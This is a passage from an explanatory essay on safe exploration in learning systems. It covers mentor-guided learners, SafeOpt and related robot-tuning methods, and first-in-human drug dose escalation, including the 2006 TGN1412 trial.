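The learner can therefore borrow the mentor's action from a similar situation *x′*, and the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If *L* were 0.1 per millimetre, borrowing the action would add at most one percentage point of risk. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails, unless the measure of distance puts those two spots far apart.

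Even with this assumption, a learner that rarely asks can face near-certain catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing a world in which situations are random numbers between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other carries a small risk in the middle of the section but none at its edges. The safe action varies without any pattern across sections, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in another.

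Suppose a learner asks 1,000 questions over a million steps divided into 10,000 sections, with *L* = 1. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those, which leads to around 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. The expected number of catastrophes is about 11, so the learner's chance of avoiding them all is roughly one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to survive.

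The number of sections matters. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the learner would have a fair chance of surviving, and with 1,000, it could ask about every one. For any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, some number of sections in between makes the regret approach 1. This holds even if the learner knows *L* and the full sequence of situations in advance.

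The construction works because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn. The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules "operate if the spot is larger than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold leads to operating on a smaller spot and leaving a larger one alone. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, the theorem holds even when an adversary chooses the situations freely.

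The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it queries the mentor, then lowers the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently. At other times it picks a candidate at random according to the weights. It takes the action that candidate proposes only if it has a record of the mentor taking the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise it queries the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check limits the damage from each one.

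When a single number describes each situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/3), while the number of questions grows roughly as *T*^(5/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a run of a million steps would involve 100,000 questions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that any policy class that can be learned where there is no risk of catastrophe can also be learned where there is, if the learner can ask for help. They also prove that local generalization, or some substitute, is necessary. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, and no learner can avoid every such departure.

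### Adding reward, and the cost of many dimensions

In the 2024 model, only survival counts. The 2025 paper adds ordinary reward, in a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states and may include irreversible actions. The learner gets one run with no resets. Its regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the regret is *T* − 1, so a learner in Hell can no longer pass the test.

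Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm with a strong enough safety guarantee earns high reward without any changes. If its total shortfall in safety over all steps is at most *R* for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, then its regret in reward is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. Some of those payoff functions can represent the chance that an action leads away from the states the mentor would visit. A learner that does well on all of them must visit nearly the same states as the mentor, so it earns nearly the same reward. When *R* goes to zero, the average regret per step does too.

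However, the bounds weaken rapidly as situations become more complex. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bounds on the average regret and on the share of steps with a question both shrink roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). The table shows how long a run must be before this factor falls to one tenth, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation, *n* | Steps before the factor falls to 0.1 |
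|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10²² |

At one step per second, 10¹² steps take more than 31,000 years. The number is so large because the learner needs an answer near every situation it may meet, and the number of answers needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Starting from a set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably, but Plaut and colleagues leave this to future work. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it also takes too much computation.

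### A known safe policy

A learner without a mentor may still have a baseline policy. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), methods that rely on such a policy generally also assume that a single step can do only limited damage and that the baseline stays below the safety limit by a known margin.

The margin between the baseline's rate of harm and the limit lets the learner explore. Suppose the limit is 5%, the baseline causes harm in 2% of cases, and an untried policy might cause harm every time. The learner can use the untried policy in 3% of cases, because 0.97 × 2% + 3% is just under 5%. If the baseline were exactly at the limit, the learner would have to keep using it forever, as in the single-cell case with zero tolerance. If one step could do unlimited damage, even a tiny share of untried actions might break the limit.

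### The option to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut remove the limit on damage and instead let the learner abstain. At each step it can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The existing policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a rate of at most *L* as situations become less familiar.

Caution is necessary in this model. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar ones is infinite, a learner that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. But caution isn't always enough. Suppose *L* is 1, the run lasts 1,000 steps, and every situation is at distance 1,000 from the familiar ones. Always abstaining may forgo a total reward of 1,000, and committing even once may lose 999. No learner can guarantee sublinear regret under these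 conditions.

When situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the proposed algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situations, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of *T*, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each box until committing there proves harmful on average. With *L* = 1 and a million steps, the radius is about 14, so a mistake inside the region loses roughly 14 at most. The regret bound also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

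The method works only if doing nothing is safe, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do serious harm. The method also treats a loss as acceptable if the run is long enough, which suits financial losses better than deaths. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every *T*.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

A learner can also start with a cautious policy and hand control to it whenever the risk gets too high. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the cautious policy comes from a simulator or from recorded data, and a budget limits the total cost of unsafe behaviour in each episode. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the future cost if the learner takes that action and then hands over. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes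 over immediately. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the learner may take an action with a forecast of 3 but not one with a forecast of 5.

The learner builds a model of the world from its data and practises in it. A practice run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn. It therefore looks for safe ways to do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and regret is sublinear. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in every model of the world that is plausible at the start, and that there is a known limit on how sharply the effects of actions can change.

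A neural-network version was tested on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car's average reward rose to roughly double that of the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. However, the car returned to a starting position between episodes, and the theory does not yet cover a learner that has only one continuous run.

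### A chosen level of risk

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a risk level α that the user is willing to accept. It assumes a safe policy whose true risk is at most α, and a new policy that may be better but is untested. The method mixes the two by capping the mixture's probability of choosing an action at a multiple of the safe policy's probability. If the safe policy chooses an action 2% of the time, the new policy chooses it 40% of the time and the multiple is 5, the action's share becomes 10%, before rescaling to make all the shares add up to one.

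The method sets the cap by reweighting records from the safe policy, much as tests on recorded data do. It starts with a cap so low that the resulting policy matches the safe one, then raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimated risk, with an allowance for the next unseen case, exceeds α. It raises the cap gradually because estimating the risk of many candidate policies and deploying the boldest one that looks safe would favour candidates whose risk the data happen to understate.

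For losses between 0 and 1 and α below one half, the expected loss is then at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single record. With α = 5% and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%. The theorem requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. A violation here was only a useless proposal, so the result is about efficiency and has little bearing on dangerous trials.

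### A finite number of unsafe trials

The last approach accepts that the learner will do some harm and limits how often it takes unsafe actions. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The learner does not know in advance which ones are unsafe. In the strictest version, it stops using a machine as soon as that machine causes damage. It never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe machine causes damage at most once.

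If an unsafe machine causes damage with probability μ per use, the learner will use it 1/μ times on average before discarding it. Two unsafe machines with damage rates of 10% and 1% will therefore be used about 110 times in total, on average. For ten machines chosen at random, two of them unsafe with damage rates of at least 1%, the expected time to find both is at most about 1,080 rounds. Castellano and colleagues contrast this finite total with standard problems of this kind, in which regret grows without limit.

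A looser version allows machines with a low rate of damage. The learner then needs repeated evidence against a machine before discarding it, and will sometimes discard a safe one. When damage is delayed, the learner takes more unsafe actions before it can identify them.

These results guarantee, with probability one, only that the learner eventually finds every unsafe machine. It must first survive the damage those machines cause, so the approach does not help in Heaven or Hell. Rare harms also take a long time to find. A machine that causes damage once in a million uses will run a million times on average before the learner discards it.

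### Checking the assumptions before deployment

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions, and the methods differ in how far a developer can verify those assumptions in advance. Prinster and colleagues argue that assumptions should reflect what practitioners know. Their theorem requires smoothness only of the learner's own policy, and the cap enforces that smoothness. Developers can also mix in a small share of the safe policy so that the new policy never rules out an action the safe policy might take. They can use existing data to check whether the lowest cap passes the test. The remaining assumptions concern the true risk of the safe policy, for which there may be a long record, and the stability of the cases the system will meet, which operators can monitor.

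The other methods depend more heavily on facts about the world. No finite set of tests can establish local generalization, because a normally safe action could always be fatal in some narrow range of untested situations. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm must measure distances between situations perfectly. This amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which remains a major open problem. Liaw and Plaut require the learner to know both *L* and how noisy its rewards are. In the race car, uncertainty was measured by the disagreement among several neural networks. The five successful repetitions suggest that this measure was good enough for that car and course.

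Developers also need evidence that the baseline is safe. By the rule of three, showing that its rate of harm is below one in a million would take about three million exposures without harm. Developers can therefore justify the assumptions fairly well when harm is frequent and mild. For rare disasters, they have to rely on knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work, such as the top speed of a motor or the strength of a barrier.

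### Safety "with high probability"

There are also arguments for and against calling a system safe when its guarantee holds only with high probability. One argument in favour is that noisy data can always mislead, so any guarantee that depends on it has to allow some chance of failure. Developers can make that chance very small without needing vastly more data. With the margin that Galesloot and colleagues place around each estimated probability, cutting the allowed error from 5% to one in a million takes only about four times as many observations. Castellano and colleagues note that methods based on a known model can enforce limits with certainty but tend to perform poorly when the uncertainty is large.

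The first argument against complete safety is that the guarantees meant to hold with high probability only limit averages. Wendl and colleagues limit the expected cost of an episode. If the cost were the number of crashes and the limit were 0.01, a thousand episodes could produce ten crashes on average without breaking the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues limit the average risk over all cases and acknowledge that this gives less assurance about individual ones. An average risk of 1% could mean 0.5% for 95% of patients and 10.5% for the rest.

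The allowed error, δ, also doesn't include the chance that the assumptions are wrong. If engineers are 95% confident that a cautious policy is safe in every plausible model, the theorem cannot give them more than 95% confidence in the result, even if δ is one in a million. Collecting more data of the same kind lowers δ, but it may not reduce the 5% chance that the assumption is wrong.

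## Robots and machines that learn on real hardware

The rule of three uses only whether each trial caused harm. Tests on a machine usually provide more information. An engineer tuning a robot can measure how far it leaned before it steadied itself, or how close a motor came to its temperature limit. If the engineer knows how fast the safety margin can shrink as a setting changes, a single measurement can show that a range of untried settings is safe. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, and its successors rely on this idea. Exposure grows as the algorithm allows the machine to run under more settings, while the number of machines stays the same, often at one.

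### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

Suppose an engineer wants to adjust how strongly a drone's controller corrects a tilt. A weak correction is safe but sluggish, and a very strong one may make the drone shake. Each test flight gives a noisy measurement of performance, and a setting counts as safe if its true performance is at least *h*. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe SafeOpt's procedure, which runs as follows:

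1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe. It serves as the baseline policy.
2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the performance of every setting and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The standard deviation is small near settings the drone has tried and large far from them.
3. It draws a confidence band around the predictions, extending β standard deviations above and below. If β is large enough, the true performance lies inside the band at every setting, throughout the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ.
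4. It adds a new setting *x′* to the safe set if some setting *x* already in the set satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*) ≥ *h*. Here ℓ(*x*) is the bottom of the band at *x*, and *L* is the steepest slope the performance curve can have.
5. It picks out the safe settings that might turn out to be the best, and those near the edge where a good result could bring new settings into the set. From these it tries the one with the widest band, then returns to step 2.

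The theorems about learners that ask a mentor also need a bound like *L*. With valid values of β and *L*, SafeOpt avoids every unsafe setting with probability at least 1 − δ. It also converges to the best setting it can reach by enlarging the safe set in this way.

For example, if the algorithm estimates that performance at the starting setting exceeds *h* by 1.0 ± 0.2, the true margin is at least 0.8. If the margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of change in the setting, it cannot reach zero within 0.8/2 = 0.4 units. The algorithm therefore certifies every setting within 0.4 of the start as safe.

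How far the safe set grows after that depends on the margin measured at its edge. Suppose the margin really falls by 1 per unit, and each new measurement is accurate but again has an uncertainty of ±0.2. At 0.4, the estimated margin is 0.6 ± 0.2, enough to certify another 0.2 units. The next steps are 0.1 and 0.05, and they keep shrinking, so the set never grows past 0.8, although settings up to 1.0 are safe. Repeated measurements would reduce the uncertainty and let the set grow somewhat further.

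The same calculation fails if the slope bound is too low. If the true slope is 4, the margin falls by 1.6 over the first 0.4 units. Even if the margin started at 1.2, the top of the band, it would be −0.4 at the edge. The first trial there would break the limit, and the measurement at the starting point would not have shown this in advance. With the correct bound, the algorithm would have certified only 0.2 units.

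### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best setting, choosing between them by comparing the widths of confidence bands. This comparison makes little sense when safety and usefulness have different units, such as the temperature of a gripper and the force of its grip. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, therefore separated the two tasks. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first tries only settings that could enlarge the safe set, until the bands at all such settings are narrower than a chosen tolerance. It then searches the safe set for the most useful setting, using a standard optimisation method.

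In simulations of 30 randomly generated problems with 10 starting points each, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. It also has a practical advantage in medicine, because clinicians need to ask a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable during the first stage and can measure its benefit later.

Sui and colleagues then used StageOpt to choose patterns of spinal-cord stimulation that would improve the grip of a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) without causing pain or harm. The patient completed 564 trials over ten weeks, each with one fixed pattern on a 32-channel electrode. The algorithm chose the pattern, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 iterations, the physicians were confident that it had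 found the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the best one a physician had chosen.

This is encouraging evidence on safety, since each trial could have hurt the patient. It is weaker evidence on benefit, because there was one patient and no comparison group. The method also assumes, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same for ten weeks. If the patient's grip improved with practice, later stimulation patterns would look better than earlier ones even if they weren't. Algorithms that set drug doses must handle the same kind of change.

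### Reaching safe settings across a gap

Neither algorithm can reach a safe range of settings if dangerous settings separate it from the range where the search began. If a robot balances well at low and high settings but falls at those in between, a search that starts at the low settings never reaches the high ones, even if the best setting is there.

A robot takes time to fall, however, and a controller can step in before it does. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) use this delay to search the whole range of settings. Their algorithm begins like SafeOpt. It then also varies the robot's starting position to find the states from which a known setting can still bring the robot back to safety. It tries settings outside the safe set only after that. If the robot reaches the border of the states it can recover from, the algorithm interrupts the trial and switches to a backup policy.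 If the algorithm searched the whole range before finding many recoverable states, it would have to interrupt most of the trials. Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to balance.

All these methods suit machines with only a few settings. SafeOpt and StageOpt check a grid of combinations of settings. With 25 values per setting, the grid has 625 points for two settings and 244 million for six. A neural network that controls a walking robot may have thousands of adjustable numbers, so researchers have needed other ways to keep such robots safe.

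### A walking robot with a recovery policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a team mostly from Google trained a 12.7 kg four-legged robot using two policies. A learner policy practiced the task, and a separate recovery policy was meant to return the robot to a stable stance. The recovery policy took over whenever the robot entered a "safety trigger set", which included warning signs such as a body height below 20 cm or above 30 cm, or a tilt of more than about 15 degrees. The learner received a penalty for each takeover, to encourage it to avoid the trigger set.

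The robot learned to walk with less energy, to walk with its left and right feet close together (the "catwalk"), and to balance on two diagonally opposite legs. Yang and colleagues pre-trained the balancing policy in simulation and trained the other two policies from scratch on the robot. They reported fewer than five falls, and Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, puts the number at four, all during two-leg balancing.

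| Skill | Training time | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 minutes | 4 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps on two legs |

An earlier method, Recovery RL, also avoided falls at the start of the catwalk task, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, so the learner had little chance to learn. Other standard methods could not collect ten runs without a fall.

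Still, 74 minutes without a fall is a short record. The rule of three, applied to minutes instead of cases, gives an upper bound of 3/74 falls per minute, or about 2.4 per hour. In the balancing task the robot fell once every seven minutes on average, even though the recovery policy was in control most of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this policy sometimes fails to prevent a fall.

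The counts also leave out some preparation. Before training began, the researchers adjusted the trigger set on the real robot by running a random policy and looking for limits that would prevent falls. They also had to simplify the rule for handing control back to the learner. In the full design, the recovery policy keeps control until a model of the robot's motion predicts that the learner will stay out of the trigger set for a given number of steps. The real robot had too little computing power for this prediction, so its recovery policy kept control for one second instead. In simulated catwalk training with the full design, raising the required number of steps from 0 to 20 (about a third of a second) cut average falls from 551 to 204, but nearly doubled the use of the recovery policy and slightly lowered the reward.

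### Learning how the machine moves

The legged robot relied on a model of motion written by engineers. A learner can instead build such a model from its own data and use it to judge policies it hasn't tried. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a policy is acceptable if its expected cost stays within a limit under every model of the machine's dynamics that fits the data so far, or if it is close enough to a policy that passes this test. Like StageOpt, ActSafe has two stages. It first runs the acceptable policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, which improves the model and expands the set of acceptable policies. It then pursues reward.

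Yarden As and colleagues prove that a version of ActSafe based on Gaussian processes stays safe with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. A second version, which the proof does not cover, uses neural networks to learn from camera images. It had significantly fewer safety violations than other methods on simulated benchmarks.

ActSafe has to return the machine to a starting position after each episode, which is awkward for a drone in flight. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their drone starts in a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. Every plan must avoid obstacles and be able to end in that region under all plausible models of the dynamics. Among the plans that pass, the algorithm chooses one that would reach an unfamiliar state if one optimistically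 chosen model were correct. The drone then either reaches that state and collects data there, or drifts off the predicted path, which shows that the chosen model was wrong. It doesn't have to fly back to the safe region, because it can make a new plan on the way.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that this method learns the dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, in one continuous run, while staying safe with high probability. An extended version also earns nearly the best reward available. In tests on car-racing and drone-navigation problems, it quickly approached optimal performance and stayed safe. The noise in the machine's motion limits how small the tolerance can be, and the method cannot reach a good policy if every route to it passes through unsafe ones. Evidence from physical machines is limited, and the small race car that Wendl and colleagues trained still needed resets.

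### Where the bounds come from

The proofs for these methods require someone to know in advance how irregular the machine's behaviour can be. In SafeOpt, this knowledge enters through the slope bound *L* and also through β. One standard formula for β is

β = *B* + *R*√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

*R* represents the measurement noise, and γ is the most that the trials so far could have revealed about the performance curve. *B* is an upper bound on the curve's norm, which grows as the curve becomes more jagged. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive *B* from what engineers normally know about a machine. Choosing a very high *B* to be safe makes the band so wide that the algorithm may never certify a new setting.

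Programmers have therefore replaced the formula with a fixed number, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a summary for control engineers, that with such substitutes "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost".

The substitutes can also cause real safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial performance curve with a norm of 10. With β fixed at 2, the algorithm tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. They then calculated β from a valid formula with δ = 1%, which allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. There were 1,338 failures when they entered a norm of 2.5 and none when they entered the true norm. Since the formula never gives a β smaller than the norm entered, the true norm made the confidence band at least five times as wide as it was with β = 2.

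These runs show that a common guess can fail badly on a fairly simple problem, but not how often it fails on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such guesses have worked in reported applications, but they object to relying on them because SafeOpt is meant for cases where every violation is serious. A user who finds a good value of β by trial and error has already taken the risks the algorithm was supposed to prevent.

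Their alternative, LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety check. It certifies a setting *x′* after measuring *y* at a setting *x* if

*y* − *E* − *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*) ≥ *h*,

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process now only suggests which certified setting to try next, so a bad value of β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. If *L* and *E* are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, and this guarantee is certain instead of merely very probable. In return, it gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, although it performed well in simulations.

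LoSBO would still fail in the example where the true slope is 4 and the engineer believes it is 2. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that a slope bound is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its own algorithm estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and comes with a proof of safety. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data. But Fiedler and colleagues point out that the trials used to estimate the slope must already be safe, and the same is true of trials used to estimate the norm.

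Whether a slope bound is believable depends on the machine. Engineers can sometimes derive one from physics or a detailed simulator, as Fiedler and colleagues suggest. A bound on how sharply a patient's discomfort can change from one electrode pattern to the next is much harder to justify. Sui and colleagues recognise that slope bounds can be hard to estimate, and they describe a version of StageOpt that uses only the confidence band and so depends entirely on β. Newer methods still have this problem, since Prajapat and colleagues also assume a known bound on the norm of the dynamics.

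### Counting violations instead

Some researchers have given up the full guarantee of safety. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) say that the assumptions behind their method, CERL, are hard to satisfy realistically, which makes a theoretical guarantee of safe exploration practically impossible in general. They kept the cautious design and measured how often it broke the safety limit.

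CERL trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next and evaluates each policy using the most pessimistic prediction. It also slows its updates as the policy approaches the safety limit. In three simulated navigation tasks with camera images, the limit was an average safety penalty of 25 per 1,000-step episode. CERL stayed within it throughout five million training steps, while two established methods needed about 1.5 million steps to meet it. CERL's final reward was slightly lower than a competing method's in one task.

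Counting violations is a reasonable approach for many machines. It tests the whole system, including assumptions that nobody can check on paper, and it lets engineers compare methods that have no proofs. Fiedler and colleagues agree that when a crash only spoils an experiment, a method that tolerates a few crashes may learn a better policy than SafeOpt.

But violations can be counted only after they happen, and a clean count in simulation is weak evidence about a physical machine that behaves differently. CERL's limit also applies to the average cost of an episode, but As and colleagues note that many real applications need safety at every step. Google's robot could fall four times and continue training. If one fall could destroy the machine or injure someone, engineers would need a defensible slope bound or a thoroughly tested recovery policy before the first trial.

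## Drug trials that start with a few people

Once a volunteer has swallowed a new drug, doctors can treat the symptoms but usually can't remove the drug. Nobody knows in advance how steeply harm will rise with the dose, which is the kind of knowledge SafeOpt needs. Drug developers therefore start with low doses and small groups, and wait between groups.

### From animals to ordinary use

Before testing a drug in people, toxicologists usually test it in at least two animal species to find the highest dose with no observable adverse effect (NOAEL). They convert this to a human dose by body surface area, dividing a rat's dose per kilogram by about 6.2 and a monkey's by about 3.1. The traditional first human dose is at most a tenth of the converted dose for the most sensitive species, and exposure then increases in phases.

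| Phase | Main question | Usual number of people |
|---|---|---|
| I | Which doses can people tolerate, and how does the body handle the drug? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers |
| II | Does the drug seem to work, and at which dose? | Up to several hundred patients |
| III | Does it work better than a placebo or the standard treatment, and what are its commoner side effects? | About 300 to 3,000 patients |
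| After approval | Which rare or late harms appear in ordinary use? | Thousands to millions |

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the rule of three implies that the harm could still occur in one in 1,000 patients. Trials also tend to leave out frail and pregnant patients. Doctors and companies therefore keep reporting suspected reactions after approval, and the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

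Several bodies can stop a trial. An ethics committee reviews the plan before anyone enrols and can withdraw its approval. The regulator authorises the trial and can suspend it. Large trials often also have a data monitoring board, a small group of outside clinicians and statisticians who see the results for each treatment while everyone else remains blind to them. The board advises the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial), which decides whether to continue. Small phase I trials often have no such board, so the sponsor and the investigator judge each dose increase themselves.

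### The 3+3 rule

Cancer drugs are often too toxic for healthy volunteers, so patients take part in phase I. The traditional rule for raising the dose is known as 3+3:

1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none has a serious reaction, go up to the next dose. If two or more do, stop.
3. If exactly one does, treat three more at the same dose. Go up if none of these has a serious reaction, and otherwise stop.

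When the trial stops, investigators normally recommend the dose below. If the true rate of serious reactions at a dose is *p*, the chance of going up is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients reacts. The second is the chance that exactly one of them reacts and none of the next three does. Their sum is the chance that the rule lets a dose through, which is 91% if the dose seriously harms 10% of patients, 49% if it harms 30% and 17% if it harms 50%.

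The rule also often leads to a dose that is too low. Suppose five doses have true reaction rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and oncologists are looking for the dose with a rate of 30%. Multiplying the chances of moving up from each dose to the next shows that the trial recommends the right dose only 26% of the time. It recommends a lower dose, or none, 69% of the time, and the most toxic dose 5% of the time. Each decision uses results from at most six patients at the current dose and none from the other doses.

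### A curve that changes with each patient

In *Continual Reassessment Method*, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed using all the results so far to choose the next dose. Before the trial, investigators choose a target rate of serious reactions and write down a family of curves relating dose to toxicity. After each patient, the method gives more weight to the curves that better predicted the outcome. The next patient receives the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

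A simplified version with three curves, equally weighted at the start, shows the calculation. Suppose none of three patients reacts at dose 1, none of three at dose 2, and two of six at dose 3.

| Dose | Mild curve | Middle curve | Harsh curve | Estimate after 12 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 5% | 22% | 8% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 32% | 13% |
| 3 | 4% | 20% | 45% | 23% |
| 4 | 9% | 30% | 55% | 33% |
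| 5 | 25% | 50% | 71% | 52% |

The harsh curve predicted more reactions than occurred at the two lowest doses, and the mild one predicted fewer than occurred at dose 3, so the middle curve now has 71% of the weight. With a target reaction rate of 30%, the new method moves up to dose 4, whereas under 3+3, investigators would stop and recommend dose 2. Dose 4 is the right dose if the middle curve is true, but if the harsh curve is true, the next patient has a 55% chance of a serious reaction.

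Simulations by O'Quigley and colleagues favoured the new method, which concentrated patients near the target dose. But in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs*, Korn, Midthune and colleagues (1994) found that it treated more patients at very high doses and took longer than the standard design. In *Some practical improvements in the continual reassessment method for phase I studies*, Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi (1995) responded by changing the method to treat several patients at a time and never raise the dose by more than one level. In their simulations, these changes cut toxicity by 20% to 35% and trial length by at least half, with little loss of accuracy.

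The modified method is therefore the better choice when accuracy matters and the curves are plausible. Its restrictions determine whether it is also safer. For example, a ban on raising the dose immediately after a serious reaction would have blocked the move to dose 4 if the last patient had reacted. Neither method protects much against harms that appear after the observation period or that were absent at every lower dose. Two trials in healthy volunteers failed in those ways.

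### London, March 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in its first human trial at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital. Six received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and two received saline. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues treated the six in intensive care and described the cases in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

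The infusions began ten minutes apart and lasted three to six minutes each. Severe headaches started in five men after a median of 60 minutes, and all six who had received the drug had lower back muscle pain within 95 minutes. Seven of the eight infusions had begun by the end of the first hour, so staff could learn almost nothing from the first man before they treated the last.

The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signals that immune cells use to cause inflammation. One man's lungs began to fail after five hours. At eight hours the median lymphocyte count had fallen by about 97%, but the blood samples had gone to an outside laboratory and the results did not come back in time. By 16 hours all six men were in intensive care. All of them survived, though two needed organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

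The dose was 1/500th of the highest dose given to macaques, apparently without harm. But the assumption that a macaque's immune system would react like a person's was wrong. Science Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that investigators later reproduced the effect in a laboratory. Human blood cells released the inflammatory signals when the antibody was fixed to a surface, and the men had received close to the dose with the greatest effect.

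A calculation from the drug's mechanism would have given a warning. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports that the Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006), which the British government set up after the accident, estimated that a dose of 0.1 mg/kg would occupy 86% to 91% of the CD28 receptors. In the simplest model of binding, a concentration *C* occupies a share *C*/(*C* + *K*) of the receptors, where *K* is a constant. Occupying 90% takes a concentration of 9*K*, which is 81 times the *K*/9 needed to occupy 10%. A first dose aimed at 10% would therefore have been about 0.0012 mg/kg.

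CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the expert group recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and waiting long enough for reactions to develop. Doctors call this sentinel dosing. In London, a two-hour gap would probably have limited the harm to one man. It would not have helped if the first man had received saline, and there was a one in four chance of that if the order was random. Blinded trials therefore often use a sentinel group of two people, one on the drug and one on placebo.

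### Rennes, January 2016

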